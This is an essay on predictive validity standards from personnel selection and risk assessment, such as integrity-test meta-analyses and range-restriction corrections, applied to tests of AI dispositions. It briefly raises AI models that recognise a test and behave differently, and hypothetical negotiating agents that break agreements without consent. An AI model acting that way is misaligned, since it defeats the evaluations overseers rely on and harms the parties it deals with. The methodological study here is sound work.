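# Predictive Validity Standards from Personnel Selection and Risk Assessment, Applied to AI Tests

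## What predictive validity is and how it is measured

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores on a test forecast a later outcome, such as how well an applicant does in a job or whether police rearrest a released prisoner. The concept comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. It matters most where institutions act on forecasts of conduct, as when employers screen applicants for dishonesty or judges and parole boards weigh the risk of a new offence. AI researchers now build similar tests of whether a model tends to deceive, cooperate or take risks, but they have rarely checked those tests against what the models later do in use. Psychologists and criminologists have run such checks on tests of people for decades, and their results are the best available guide to how accurate the AI tests might be.

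The test score is the predictor. The criterion is the recorded measure of the later conduct that the tester wants to predict. This record can differ from the conduct itself. A shop owner can count only the theft that is discovered, and a parole board has records of arrests, not of all crimes. The validity coefficient is the correlation between predictor and criterion. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship with the criterion.

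### Three human precedents

An integrity test is a questionnaire for job applicants, most often for work that involves cash, stock or other people's property. Some questions are openly about theft: how common the applicant thinks it is, how harshly a firm should punish it, and whether the applicant has ever taken anything from an employer. Others resemble ordinary personality inventory items about rule-following or impulsiveness. The criterion comes from personnel records some months later and may be supervisors' ratings, absences, disciplinary action or dismissal for theft.

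In a situational judgment test, the applicant reads a short description of a problem at work, such as a customer shouting at a colleague. The applicant then picks the best of four or five responses, or the one they would choose themselves. Experts usually decide beforehand which responses earn points. Employers use these tests for jobs with a lot of human contact, and some medical schools use them for admission. The criterion is usually a supervisor's or instructor's later rating of performance.

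Recidivism instruments depend much less on what people say about themselves. A court officer or prison psychologist scores defendants awaiting trial, prisoners due for release or offenders on probation by adding up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests, drug use and employment, taken partly from files and partly from an interview. Researchers then follow these people for a fixed period, often two years, and record any new arrest or conviction. Because the outcome is either yes or no, criminologists usually report the AUC instead of a correlation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not.

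### Predictive and concurrent designs

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out much of the vocabulary that testers still use. They distinguished predictive designs, in which the investigator gives the test first and records the criterion later, from concurrent designs, in which the investigator collects both at about the same time.

In employment testing, a concurrent study tests current staff and compares their scores with their managers' ratings, while a predictive study tests applicants and follows those who are hired. The test publisher SHL says in its *Guidance for the Interpretation of Validity Coefficients* that concurrent studies are more common, partly because employers need evidence before they use a test.

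Testing current staff is convenient, but they differ from applicants in two ways. Applicants have much more reason to give flattering answers. Current staff have also come through an earlier selection, and some of the worst risks may have already left or lost their jobs. Anyone who uses a concurrent coefficient to support a claim about forecasting therefore has to argue that neither difference matters much.

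### What a correlation of 0.30 means

Take a validity coefficient of 0.30 and an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test. If scores follow a bell curve, this applicant is ahead of about 84% of the others. The straight-line forecast multiplies the test score, in standard deviations, by the correlation:

expected criterion score = 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 standard deviations above average

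If supervisors' ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, this applicant's predicted rating is 53. An applicant who scored at the 84th percentile on the test is therefore predicted to perform at about the 62nd percentile.

Individual results scatter widely around the forecast. Among people who share this applicant's test score, the standard deviation of ratings is still about 95% of that in the whole group (the square root of 1 − 0.30²). About 62 in 100 of them turn out better than average, compared with 50 in 100 people chosen without a test. Textbooks often square the coefficient and report that such a test explains 9% of the variance, which sounds weaker but describes the same relationship.

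A published validity coefficient of 0.30 may not be the correlation that the researchers observed. Many published coefficients include statistical corrections, for instance for an unreliable criterion, and these can raise the figure considerably.

### Reliability, content validity and construct validity

Predictive validity is only one of the qualities that testers look for, and a test can have the others without it.

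Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores across days, rewordings and raters. A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the behaviour the tester wants to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted about 195,000 AI benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Nearly 62% of the relevant coverage went to the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and none went to evading human oversight. Those benchmarks would have poor content validity if used to judge the risk of losing control of a model, however consistent their scores.

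Construct validity, the hardest of these to define, is whether a score reflects the attribute that the tester names. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation, with a description of the sample and conditions, is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must also address other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, in which case the results should differ if the students face a threat to their money instead.

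A test can predict well even if no one is interested in its content. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but may still use a block test if the scores predict something the employer does care about.

For AI, a test that is reliable but doesn't predict behaviour is more troubling than an unreliable one. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that the reliability of psychological tests given to language models varies with the attribute, the test format and the model. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues examined both reliability and behaviour. They gave 17 models three questionnaires written for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. Reliability was moderate overall. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent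 as a sample of 150 people. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency far more, and one small model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. As theory predicts, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

Jung and colleagues then gave the models ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for male and female candidates, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and advising on moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with what the models did. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters. The researchers ran these tasks themselves, with one kind of task per questionnaire, so the result is concurrent evidence from an experiment rather than from models in use. It still clearly shows that a test can have tolerable reliability and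 some evidence of construct validity without predicting the behaviour of interest.

### How a disposition test differs from a capability test

A disposition test measures what a person or an AI model tends to do, while a capability test measures what they are able to do. AI papers usually call this tendency a "propensity". Capability testers try to draw out a model's best performance, because a few clear successes can establish that it has the ability. Disposition testers need to know how often the model usually behaves in a certain way, so a model that recognises the test and behaves differently can spoil the result.

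Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference in mathematics. They start from a standard model of capability, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. That probability is one half when θ = b, and more ability never lowers it. For a disposition, the researchers multiply a rising curve like this one by a falling one and rescale the product, so success is likely inside a band and becomes unlikely on either side.

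One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A reckless person would choose the third and an overcautious person the first, so both too little and too much risk aversion lead to the wrong answer.

Validity coefficients measure straight-line association, so they can understate a hill-shaped relationship like this one. If conduct is best at middle scores and worse at both extremes, the coefficient can be close to zero even though the scores carry a lot of information about conduct. Anyone validating a disposition test should plot the data before trusting the correlation.

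Romero-Alvarado and colleagues kept their questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect the model's leaning rather than a lack of skill. Their estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This checks prediction, but the held-out tasks were also tests, so the result doesn't establish whether the estimates predict behaviour in deployment.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, extends the method to 28 dispositions, including cooperativeness. In one test item, a drone can synchronise with five others to lift a heavy beam or refuse and try alone. Excessive cooperation also counts as a failure. In another item, the best split of a job is 50 files each, and an agent that takes on 90 to cover for its partner risks a crash.

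One language model wrote the 8,376 items in the battery. A second model judged, without being shown the intended answer, which levels of the disposition would lead to the right choice. Their answers matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other, on a seven-level scale, for 83%. Romero and colleagues present this only as a check on internal consistency. They leave testing whether scores on the battery predict what AI systems do to later experiments.

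### A hypothetical example: the bargaining test

An invented study shows what a predictive check on such a test would require. Everything in it, including the numbers, is hypothetical.

Several companies use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers over prices and delivery dates. Before an agent starts work, a tester has it play 100 short bargaining games against a scripted opponent. In each game the two sides reach an agreement, and the agent then gets a chance to profit by breaking it. The terms are simple and stay in view so that the agent doesn't break an agreement because it lost track of what it promised, which would be a capability problem. The score is the percentage of agreements the agent keeps.

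The criterion is the agent's logged rate of broken agreements during its first six months in deployment. An agreement counts as broken if the log shows that the agent departed from a term without the supplier's consent. The criterion excludes breaches that aren't logged, even if the companies care about them.

If the test works, agents that keep more agreements in the games will break fewer at work, so the raw correlation will be negative. It is simpler to use agreements kept at work as the criterion, which makes the correlation positive without changing its size. Suppose the coefficient is then 0.30, agents break 4% of their agreements at work on average, and the standard deviation of that rate is 2 percentage points. An agent one standard deviation above average on the test is expected to break 3.4% of its agreements at work.

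Each case in this study is one deployment, meaning a particular version of a model with fixed instructions and tools, working for one company. The tester runs the games on that same combination. Jung and colleagues instead treated each model as an individual, but they point out that researchers have not settled whether a model is more like an individual or a population. Counting whole models or versions as cases would hide the effect of instructions, because an agent told to win by any means may behave very differently from the same version told to protect a supplier relationship.

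It would also leave very few cases. Suppose the study covers 200 deployments of ten model versions. With ten cases, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.78, which is almost uninformative. With 200 independent cases, the interval is 0.17 to 0.42. The 200 deployments are not fully independent, because those that share a version probably behave alike, so the true uncertainty lies between the two. If the tester ran the games only once per version to save money, every deployment of that version would have the same score, and the study would have only ten distinct scores.

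## Integrity tests and statistical corrections to validity coefficients

Researchers have compared integrity test scores with conduct at work hundreds of times, but their estimates of how well the tests predict job performance still differ by a factor of more than two. They disagree about which studies to count and about two statistical corrections that together can nearly double a validity coefficient.

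### Overt and personality-based tests

Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about theft. Early examples are the Reid Report (1951) and the Stanton Survey (1964). An applicant might have to say whether a cashier who pockets $5 should lose the job. Personality-based tests disguise their purpose with questions that might cover whether the applicant enjoys taking chances, often gets into arguments or finishes dull tasks on time.

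Publishers have said that their personality-based integrity tests measure different qualities, including moral reasoning, hostility and energy level. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, suspected that these tests all measure conscientiousness, the trait of being dependable, careful and responsible.

The market for these questionnaires grew after Congress restricted the main alternative, the polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Many firms had used it to screen staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from using lie detectors. According to Cross's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1989), this ended 85% of the testing then taking place. Questionnaires were cheap and remained legal. Ones and colleagues cite a 1989 review that counted 43 integrity tests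 in use in the United States.

### The 1993 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger samples. The best known on integrity tests is Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt's *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), which drew on 665 validity coefficients and about 576,000 data points. Their 1992 technical report gives more detail. The researchers wrote to or telephoned the publishers of all 43 tests, and some sent computer printouts that nobody had written up. Only 247 of the 665 coefficients came from published studies or reviews. Of the 665, 222 used job performance as the criterion, and the other 443 used misconduct at work, such as theft, absence, drug use and rule-breaking.

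The main result was a corrected validity of 0.41 for supervisors' ratings of job performance. It is based on only 23 of the 222 performance coefficients, those from predictive studies of job applicants. All 222 together gave 0.34. Ones and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the smaller set, since employers give these tests to applicants and want to predict their later performance. But the average observed correlation in those studies was 0.25, and statistical corrections raised it to 0.41.

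The comparison between concurrent and predictive studies also depended on how Ones and colleagues averaged the results. When they weighted studies by sample size, the corrected validity for performance was higher in concurrent studies (0.37) than in predictive ones (0.31). When they weighted all studies equally, it was lower in concurrent studies (0.23) than in predictive ones (0.43). One very large study in each group caused the reversal, and the researchers called the comparison inconclusive.

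### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

Supervisors' ratings are a noisy criterion. When two supervisors rate the same employees, their ratings typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. Personnel researchers use this correlation as the reliability of the ratings. Part of each rating depends on which supervisor happened to give it, and no test of the employee can forecast that part, so it lowers the validity coefficient. The correction, which dates from 1904, is

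corrected r = observed r / √(criterion reliability)

With an observed correlation of 0.20 and a reliability of 0.60, the corrected figure is 0.20 / 0.775 = 0.26.

A validity coefficient corrected for unreliability in supervisor ratings estimates how well the test would correlate with the average rating from a very large number of supervisors. The correction doesn't make the test better at predicting a single supervisor's rating. Researchers normally don't correct for unreliability in the test itself, because an employer has to act on the applicant's actual score, including its errors.

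Many meta-analysts borrow the reliability figure from other studies. The two common choices are 0.60 and 0.52. Correcting with 0.60 raises a validity coefficient by 29%, and correcting with 0.52 raises it by 39%.

### Correcting for range restriction

Suppose a firm tests 100 applicants and hires the 50 with the highest scores. Only those 50 will have performance ratings, and their test scores vary much less than those of all 100. A correlation shrinks when one of its variables hardly varies, so even a good test can correlate only weakly with performance among the people hired.

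Let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people studied. If the firm hired on the test score alone, the correction is

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Researchers usually correct for reliability first and then enter the result as r. Suppose the standard deviation among those hired is 0.67 of the standard deviation among applicants. U is then 1 / 0.67 = 1.49, and the 0.26 from the last example becomes

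1.49 × 0.26 / √(1 + 0.26² × (1.49² − 1)) = 0.37

The formula raises the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.37 without any new data. It assumes that the straight-line relationship seen among those hired, and the scatter around it, would have been the same among those turned away, and nobody can check this from the hired group alone.

The corrections also widen the confidence interval. If the 0.20 came from 200 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33. After both corrections, it runs from 0.12 to 0.57, even when the 0.60 and the 0.67 are treated as exact.

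The same steps produce the 1993 headline figure. Correcting the observed validity of 0.25 for a criterion reliability of 0.52 gives 0.35, and correcting for range restriction with a U of 1.23 raises that to 0.41.

### The 2012 meta-analysis and the dispute

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, reviewed the evidence again with stricter inclusion rules. They accepted only studies that met professional standards for test validation and were designed to predict individuals' work behaviour. This left 104 studies with 134 independent samples. For job performance, the average observed correlation was 0.12, or 0.15 after correction for an unreliable criterion. For misconduct, it was 0.26, or 0.32 corrected. The tests hardly predicted who would leave the job (0.09 corrected).

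Comparing 0.15 with 0.41 exaggerates the disagreement, because the 0.41 also includes a correction for range restriction. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a closer comparison, limited to predictive studies of applicants. Each meta-analysis had about two dozen of these, with roughly 7,000 people in all. The average observed correlation with job performance was 0.25 in the 1993 analysis and 0.11 in the 2012 one. After both corrections, the figures were 0.41 and 0.18. Because the gap already exists in the raw correlations, the choice of correction formula cannot account for it.

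Two replies appeared in the same journal issue. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that the new analysis covered only part of the available evidence and counted scales that were not integrity tests. They also criticised its range restriction corrections. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), writing for the test publishers in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, said the analysis contained coding errors and objected to its exclusion of certain types of study, such as laboratory experiments, comparisons of groups known to differ in honesty, and before-and-after studies of stores that introduced a test.

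Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their inclusion criteria. Some types of excluded studies gave suspiciously high figures. For example, studies that used polygraph results produced corrected validities as high as 0.80.

The evidence supports the stricter rules on this point. A fall in a store's losses after it introduces a test may have many causes, so it doesn't show that low scorers stole more than high scorers. Ones and colleagues accepted in their 1992 report that polygraph results, store-level losses and comparisons of criminals with other people are not convincing evidence of predictive validity on their own, and treated them as evidence of construct validity.

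But the rules for including studies probably don't explain the gap. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two analyses' results for predictive studies that tested applicants and used a criterion other than self-report. They concluded that the exclusions, the corrections and chance differences in the samples of studies were all unlikely explanations. They couldn't investigate further because neither team had published a full list of its coefficients. Until those lists are published, the observed correlation between integrity tests and job performance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.25.

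### Who reports the misconduct

How well integrity tests predict misconduct depends heavily on the source of the misconduct data. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected validity of 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.11 when other people reported it, and 0.15 when the data came from the employer's records. Ones and colleagues (1992) found the same pattern with higher validities, 0.58 for admissions and 0.32 for external measures.

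Two explanations are plausible, and both are probably partly right. First, employers don't detect most petty theft, so records and coworkers' reports miss much of what the test is supposed to predict. Ones and colleagues add that, in research on young offenders, admissions correlate at about 0.50 with actual behaviour. Second, people who are frank in one questionnaire, or who hide things in it to look good, are likely to do the same in the next. Some overt tests also ask about past theft, so the test and the criterion may contain nearly the same question.

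The most extreme result in the 1992 report suggests that this overlap is large. Among about 28,000 current employees who took an overt test and reported their own misconduct at about the same time, the corrected correlation was 0.99. For applicants it was 0.46. Ones and colleagues suggest that applicants admit less. The employees' two questionnaires were probably measuring much the same willingness to admit things, since it is hard to believe that a short questionnaire could rank their actual misconduct almost perfectly.

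An employer who wants to forecast conduct should look at predictive studies of applicants with an external criterion. For these studies, the 1992 report gives validities of 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based tests when the criterion is misconduct in general. For theft alone, the validity of overt tests is 0.13. Ones and colleagues had no reliability figure for recorded theft, but when they tried a very low value of 0.30, the corrected validity rose only to 0.20. Employers often buy these tests to prevent theft, but recorded theft is among the outcomes the tests predict least well.

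### Why the corrections were too large

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a much-cited summary of 19 ways of choosing staff, with a corrected validity for each. Sackett and colleagues re-examined the meta-analyses behind it and concluded that many of the range restriction corrections were too large. They acknowledged having used and taught the same correction methods.

U cannot be calculated from a concurrent study alone, because it requires the spread of scores among applicants and a concurrent study tests only current staff. Meta-analysts therefore took U from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied it to every study in their analysis. In one European meta-analysis of ability tests, 78% of the 120 studies were concurrent and only 20 reported U. Applying U to all of them helped to raise the validity coefficient from an observed 0.29 to a corrected 0.62.

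This is a mistake because the two designs usually restrict scores to different degrees. In a concurrent study the firm hired its staff by some other method, such as an interview, before anyone took the test. The scores then vary less only to the extent that the test and the earlier method agree. Sackett and colleagues' calculation reduces to

u = √(1 − ρ² × (1 − v²))

Here u is the standard deviation of test scores among those hired divided by that among applicants, v is the same ratio for scores on the earlier method, and ρ is the correlation between the two methods among applicants. If a firm hires the top half of applicants by interview score, v is 0.60. With ρ = 0.50, u is √(1 − 0.25 × 0.64) = 0.92, so the correction raises the validity coefficient by less than 10%. Sackett and colleagues found no pair of different selection methods with a typical correlation much above 0.50.

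Hunter used the worked example's ratio of 0.67 in 1983 for a large set of ability test studies, where it helped raise the observed validity of 0.28 to 0.51, the figure in the 1998 summary. Employers in those studies had not used the test scores in hiring, so a ratio of 0.67 would have required an earlier selection method that correlated above 0.90 with the test at firms that hired half their applicants, and about 0.80 even at firms that hired one in twenty. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the ratio was 0.94.

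Some researchers had inferred U from hiring rates, which assumes that employers select only on the test. Sackett and colleagues show how inaccurate this can be with data from 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average. That rate would imply a U of 1.54 for scores on the SAT admissions test, but the actual average was 1.2.

Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they found no trustworthy value of U, because they preferred a small underestimate to what could be a large overestimate. They still corrected for unreliability in the criterion, generally assuming a reliability of 0.60. Their revised figures for predicting job performance are below. In these figures, "assessment centres" means sets of simulated work exercises.

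| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | Newer studies; smaller range correction |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | Newer studies; no range correction |
| Biographical questionnaires, with scoring fitted to past data | 0.35 | 0.38 | Newer studies |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | Newer studies |
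| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | No range correction |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | Average of two conflicting meta-analyses |
| Assessment centres | 0.37 | 0.29 | Newer studies; smaller range correction |
| Situational judgment tests | not included | 0.26 | – |
| Vocational interests | 0.10 | 0.24 | New measure of fit between person and job |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.19 | Newer studies |
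| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | No range correction for most studies |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | Counts only experience before hiring |

The figures for cognitive ability tests and unstructured interviews fell mainly because the old corrections were too large. Several of the other changes come mostly from newer data, so the table doesn't measure how much those corrections inflated each figure.

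The integrity figure of 0.31 is well above Van Iddekinge's 2012 figure of 0.18 because it averages that figure with a higher one from a 1993 meta-analysis. Sackett and colleagues accepted range restriction corrections for both meta-analyses because the underlying studies were predictive. They raised the 1993 figure from 0.41 to 0.44, reasoning that employers had probably not hired on the integrity test alone and that the original formula was wrong for that case. They then averaged 0.44 and 0.18, weighting by sample size. Neither meta-analysis found a validity near 0.31 for predictive studies of applicants, and the average does not explain why their results differ.

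### Objections to leaving out the correction

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the assumptions behind these revisions. They argue that the earlier basis for hiring could well correlate as highly as 0.90 with the test, and they cite several studies in which hiring 30% of applicants or fewer was not extreme. They also argue that the formula Sackett's team used underestimates the effect of indirect range restriction.

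In a second paper, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object to using one rule for every kind of test. They report that the ratio of restricted to unrestricted standard deviations averages above 0.90 for personality traits but is in the 0.70s for cognitive ability. They also see no good evidence that predictive and concurrent studies differ in range restriction, and cite older meta-analyses in which the two designs gave similar observed validities. This similarity is weak evidence, since current staff and applicants differ in other ways that could offset a difference in range. They propose taking the spread of scores from national data on job applicants and reducing it somewhat, because applicants for any one job are more alike. An earlier study estimated this reduction at about 10% for cognitive ability.

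Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select on ability even without an ability test, because they look at education and hold interviews that reward quick thinking. He adds that people gradually move into jobs that suit their ability. The first point is fair, although the formula above already allows for it through ρ. The second matters less, because an employer chooses among applicants, and any sorting before they applied is not range restriction for that purpose.

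Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that they support the correction whenever researchers have the information to make it. They argue that settings that would produce severe restriction exist but are uncommon. The main disagreement is over what to do when nobody recorded how the staff were hired. This matters for cognitive ability tests, where the validity estimate could be 0.31 or 0.51. It matters much less for tests of disposition. In the 2012 integrity analysis, an illustrative correction for range restriction raised the validity for job performance only from 0.15 to 0.18.

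### When the corrections would be justified for AI tests

Both problems arise in studies of AI models. In the hypothetical bargaining study, someone has to read the logs and decide whether an agent broke an agreement. With thousands of agreements, the grader will usually be another language model, and it will make mistakes. Suppose two graders score the same deployments, the rates of broken agreements they report correlate at 0.60, and the test correlates with one grader's rates at 0.20. The correction raises the test's correlation to 0.26, the same result as in the supervisor example.

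Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability is justified if the graders' mistakes are independent of each other and of the test. Two runs of the same grader don't meet that condition, because they will tend to miss the same subtle breaches, and their agreement will overstate the criterion's reliability. It would be better to compare the grader with human reviewers or an unrelated model on a sample of the same logs. The problem is worse if one grader scores both the bargaining games and the logs. A grader that is lenient toward a certain style of writing will give the same agents inflated scores on both, which raises the observed correlation much as self-reports do for people. The correction would then inflate a figure that is already too high.

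Some of the noise comes from chance rather than grading. Suppose agents' underlying rates of broken agreements average 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An average agent that makes 50 agreements will break only about two, so chance adds a standard deviation of about 2.8 points to its recorded rate. The reliability of the criterion is then about 2² / (2² + 2.8²) = 0.34. With 500 agreements per agent, it would be about 0.84. Correcting for this noise is easy to defend because its size can be calculated from the number of agreements, without borrowing a figure from another study.

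AI evaluators can often reduce the noise in grades instead of correcting for it. If single graders agree at 0.60, the average of four independent graders has a reliability of about 0.86. Few employers could find four supervisors who know the same employee well, but AI evaluators can have a log graded as many times as their budget allows.

Range restriction arises because outsiders can usually study only released models. Suppose a developer tests many candidate versions, releases the half that keep the most agreements in the games, and later finds a correlation of 0.20 among the released ones. The standard deviation of the released versions' scores would be about 0.60 times that of all the candidates' scores, and correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.32. The correction is justified if the developer has all the candidates' scores and wants to know how useful the test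 is for deciding which versions to release. A company choosing among models already on the market should use the uncorrected 0.20, because it will choose only from released models.

If the developer chose versions for their coding ability or running costs, the range restriction on bargaining scores is indirect and probably slight. If the bargaining test correlates 0.30 with whatever decided the release, the ratio is 0.97, and the correction raises the validity coefficient by only about 3%.

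An outside researcher who doesn't know the spread among unreleased versions would repeat Hunter's error by borrowing the spread of a broader collection, which might include old models and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Such a collection varies far more than the candidates a developer is choosing between. Even with the right spread, the formula depends on the assumption that the pattern among released versions continues among those held back. A developer could test this by running some of the rejected versions in simulated negotiations, which an employer cannot do with the applicants it turned away.

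## Situational judgment tests, self-reports and actual behaviour

Integrity tests depend heavily on what applicants say about their own attitudes and past. Situational judgment tests ask applicants to choose a response to a problem at work. This seems closer to watching them do the job, but they never have to act on their choice. AI researchers have borrowed both formats, and several teams have compared models' answers with how the models behave on other tasks.

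### One test item and its scoring

Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert (2023), in *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria*, used an eight-item test of cooperativeness. In one item, your boss has given you an urgent task. You have a rough plan and suspect that something is wrong with it, but you can't tell what. You worry that the flaw will cause trouble. You could call a meeting about the plan, although that would take time. The test-taker rates three actions from 1 (very unlikely to do this) to 6 (very likely):

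- start on the plan and fix problems as they come up
- hold a meeting to find the problems before starting
- invite ideas from the team and start once the plan is fairly complete

The last two actions count as cooperative, so their ratings are their scores. For the first action, the score is 7 minus the rating. Someone who rates the actions 2, 5 and 4 gets 5, 5 and 4 points, an average of 4.67 for the item. The test score is the average of the eight item scores.

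The scoring key contains a judgment about what good conduct is. Starting at once may be best if the task is urgent enough, but a person who says so loses points.

### "Should do" and "would do" instructions

Test-takers answer the item above by saying what they would do. In many other tests, they choose the best response. *Situational Judgment Tests* (Lievens and De Soete, 2015) describes the "best response" format as a measure of maximal performance and the "would do" format as a measure of typical performance. This is much the same as the difference between a capability test and a disposition test.

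Some situational judgment tests ask for the best response to a situation. People can work out the answer experts consider correct or remember it from experience, so scores depend more on cognitive ability than when a test asks what they would do. "Would do" questions ask people to describe themselves, as a personality questionnaire does. Lievens and De Soete cite a meta-analysis in which "would do" tests correlated 0.37 with agreeableness, 0.34 with conscientiousness and 0.35 with emotional stability, compared with 0.19, 0.24 and 0.12 for "best response" tests.

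Situational judgment tests can ask applicants what they would do or what the best response is. Applicants who want a job have an obvious reason to answer the first question as if it were the second. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* (2009) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,184 candidates for medical college to one of the two instructions, with the same test content. Average scores were about equal, although earlier low-stakes studies had found differences, and the two versions had the same predictive validity. However, the "best response" version correlated more highly with cognitive ability. That difference should have disappeared if every candidate had treated the two questions as the same, so the wording had some effect on how people answered.

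### How well the tests predict job performance

Michael McDaniel and colleagues published the first large meta-analysis of situational judgment tests in 2001 and found a corrected validity of 0.34 for job performance. Their 2007 update, with more data, lowered the estimate to 0.26, the same figure as in Sackett and colleagues' revised table. The average correlation in the update was 0.20 before correction.

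In 2010, Michael Christian and colleagues sorted 84 studies of situational judgment tests by what the tests were meant to measure. Validity was 0.38 for tests of teamwork, 0.28 for leadership and 0.25 for interpersonal skills. Tests predicted best when the criterion matched their content, for example when a test of interpersonal skills predicted ratings of how people dealt with others. Video versions predicted interpersonal performance better than written ones.

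In a single-response situational judgment test, the test-taker sees a situation with one response and rates how effective that response is. This format is cheaper to develop because experts don't need to write several plausible alternatives. *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests* (Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) pooled 20 samples with 3,685 people. The average correlation with job performance was 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.28), or 0.20 after correction. The interval includes the 0.20 correlation for ordinary tests, so the simpler format may predict job performance almost as well. Most of the studies took place in laboratories where the test-takers had nothing to gain from a high score.

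Lievens and Motowidlo (2015), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, note that most of the validity research behind the 0.26 and 0.34 was concurrent, meaning that it tested current staff. This could inflate the estimates, because current staff learn from the job how to handle the situations in the test, and the same experience probably improves their ratings. Applicants without that experience may differ less in what they know.

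### What the tests measure

Lievens and Motowidlo doubt that situational judgment tests measure judgment of situations at all. Their main evidence is a study in which Stefan Krumm and colleagues deleted the situation from every item of a teamwork test and left only the response options. On 71% of the items, people did about as well without it. Total scores on the two versions differed by about 3 points out of 30.

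Lievens and Motowidlo conclude that test-takers rely on general knowledge about which traits are effective at work. Someone who believes that agreeable behaviour works well will pick the agreeable option in almost any scenario. Agreeable people are more likely to believe this, which would explain why scores correlate with personality. The belief is also somewhat related to behaviour, since in several studies people who rated helpful actions as more effective behaved more helpfully in role-plays.

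The deletion experiment is good evidence that many items are easy to answer without reading the situation. But it compared the number of correct answers, and a test could keep the same average score while predicting performance less well.

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and measured how people interpreted the situation. After each description, they asked which detail mattered most for the decision and scored the answers against experts' ratings. In the item about the urgent task, the worry that hidden problems will cause trouble earned 3 points, and the possibility of a meeting earned 1. They tested 136 students and 154 employees and later collected performance ratings from their team leaders or supervisors and from their teammates.

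In both groups, adding the score for picking out the important detail to the ordinary test score explained about 3% more of the variance in task performance and 5% or slightly more of the variance in teamwork. For the students' task performance, this raised the correlation between predicted and rated performance from about 0.35 to 0.39. A later study of 266 students gave similar results. Reading a situation well seems to matter at work, and a test can measure it, though ordinary test scores may still mostly reflect general knowledge, as Lievens and Motowidlo argue.

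Wang and colleagues also asked test-takers to guess what quality each item measured. Those who guessed more accurately scored higher on the ordinary part of the test, and their teammates rated them higher too. Working out what others expect helps people in tests and at work. For AI models, recognising a test could have a very different effect on how well its scores predict behaviour in deployment. No participants in these studies were applying for jobs, so the extra questions might add less where people are trying hard to look good.

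### Samples and signs

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished two ways a test can predict behaviour, through signs and through samples. A sign is an indicator of an underlying trait, such as agreement with the statement "I finish what I start". A sample is a piece of the behaviour itself, or something very like it, such as a typing test for a typist.

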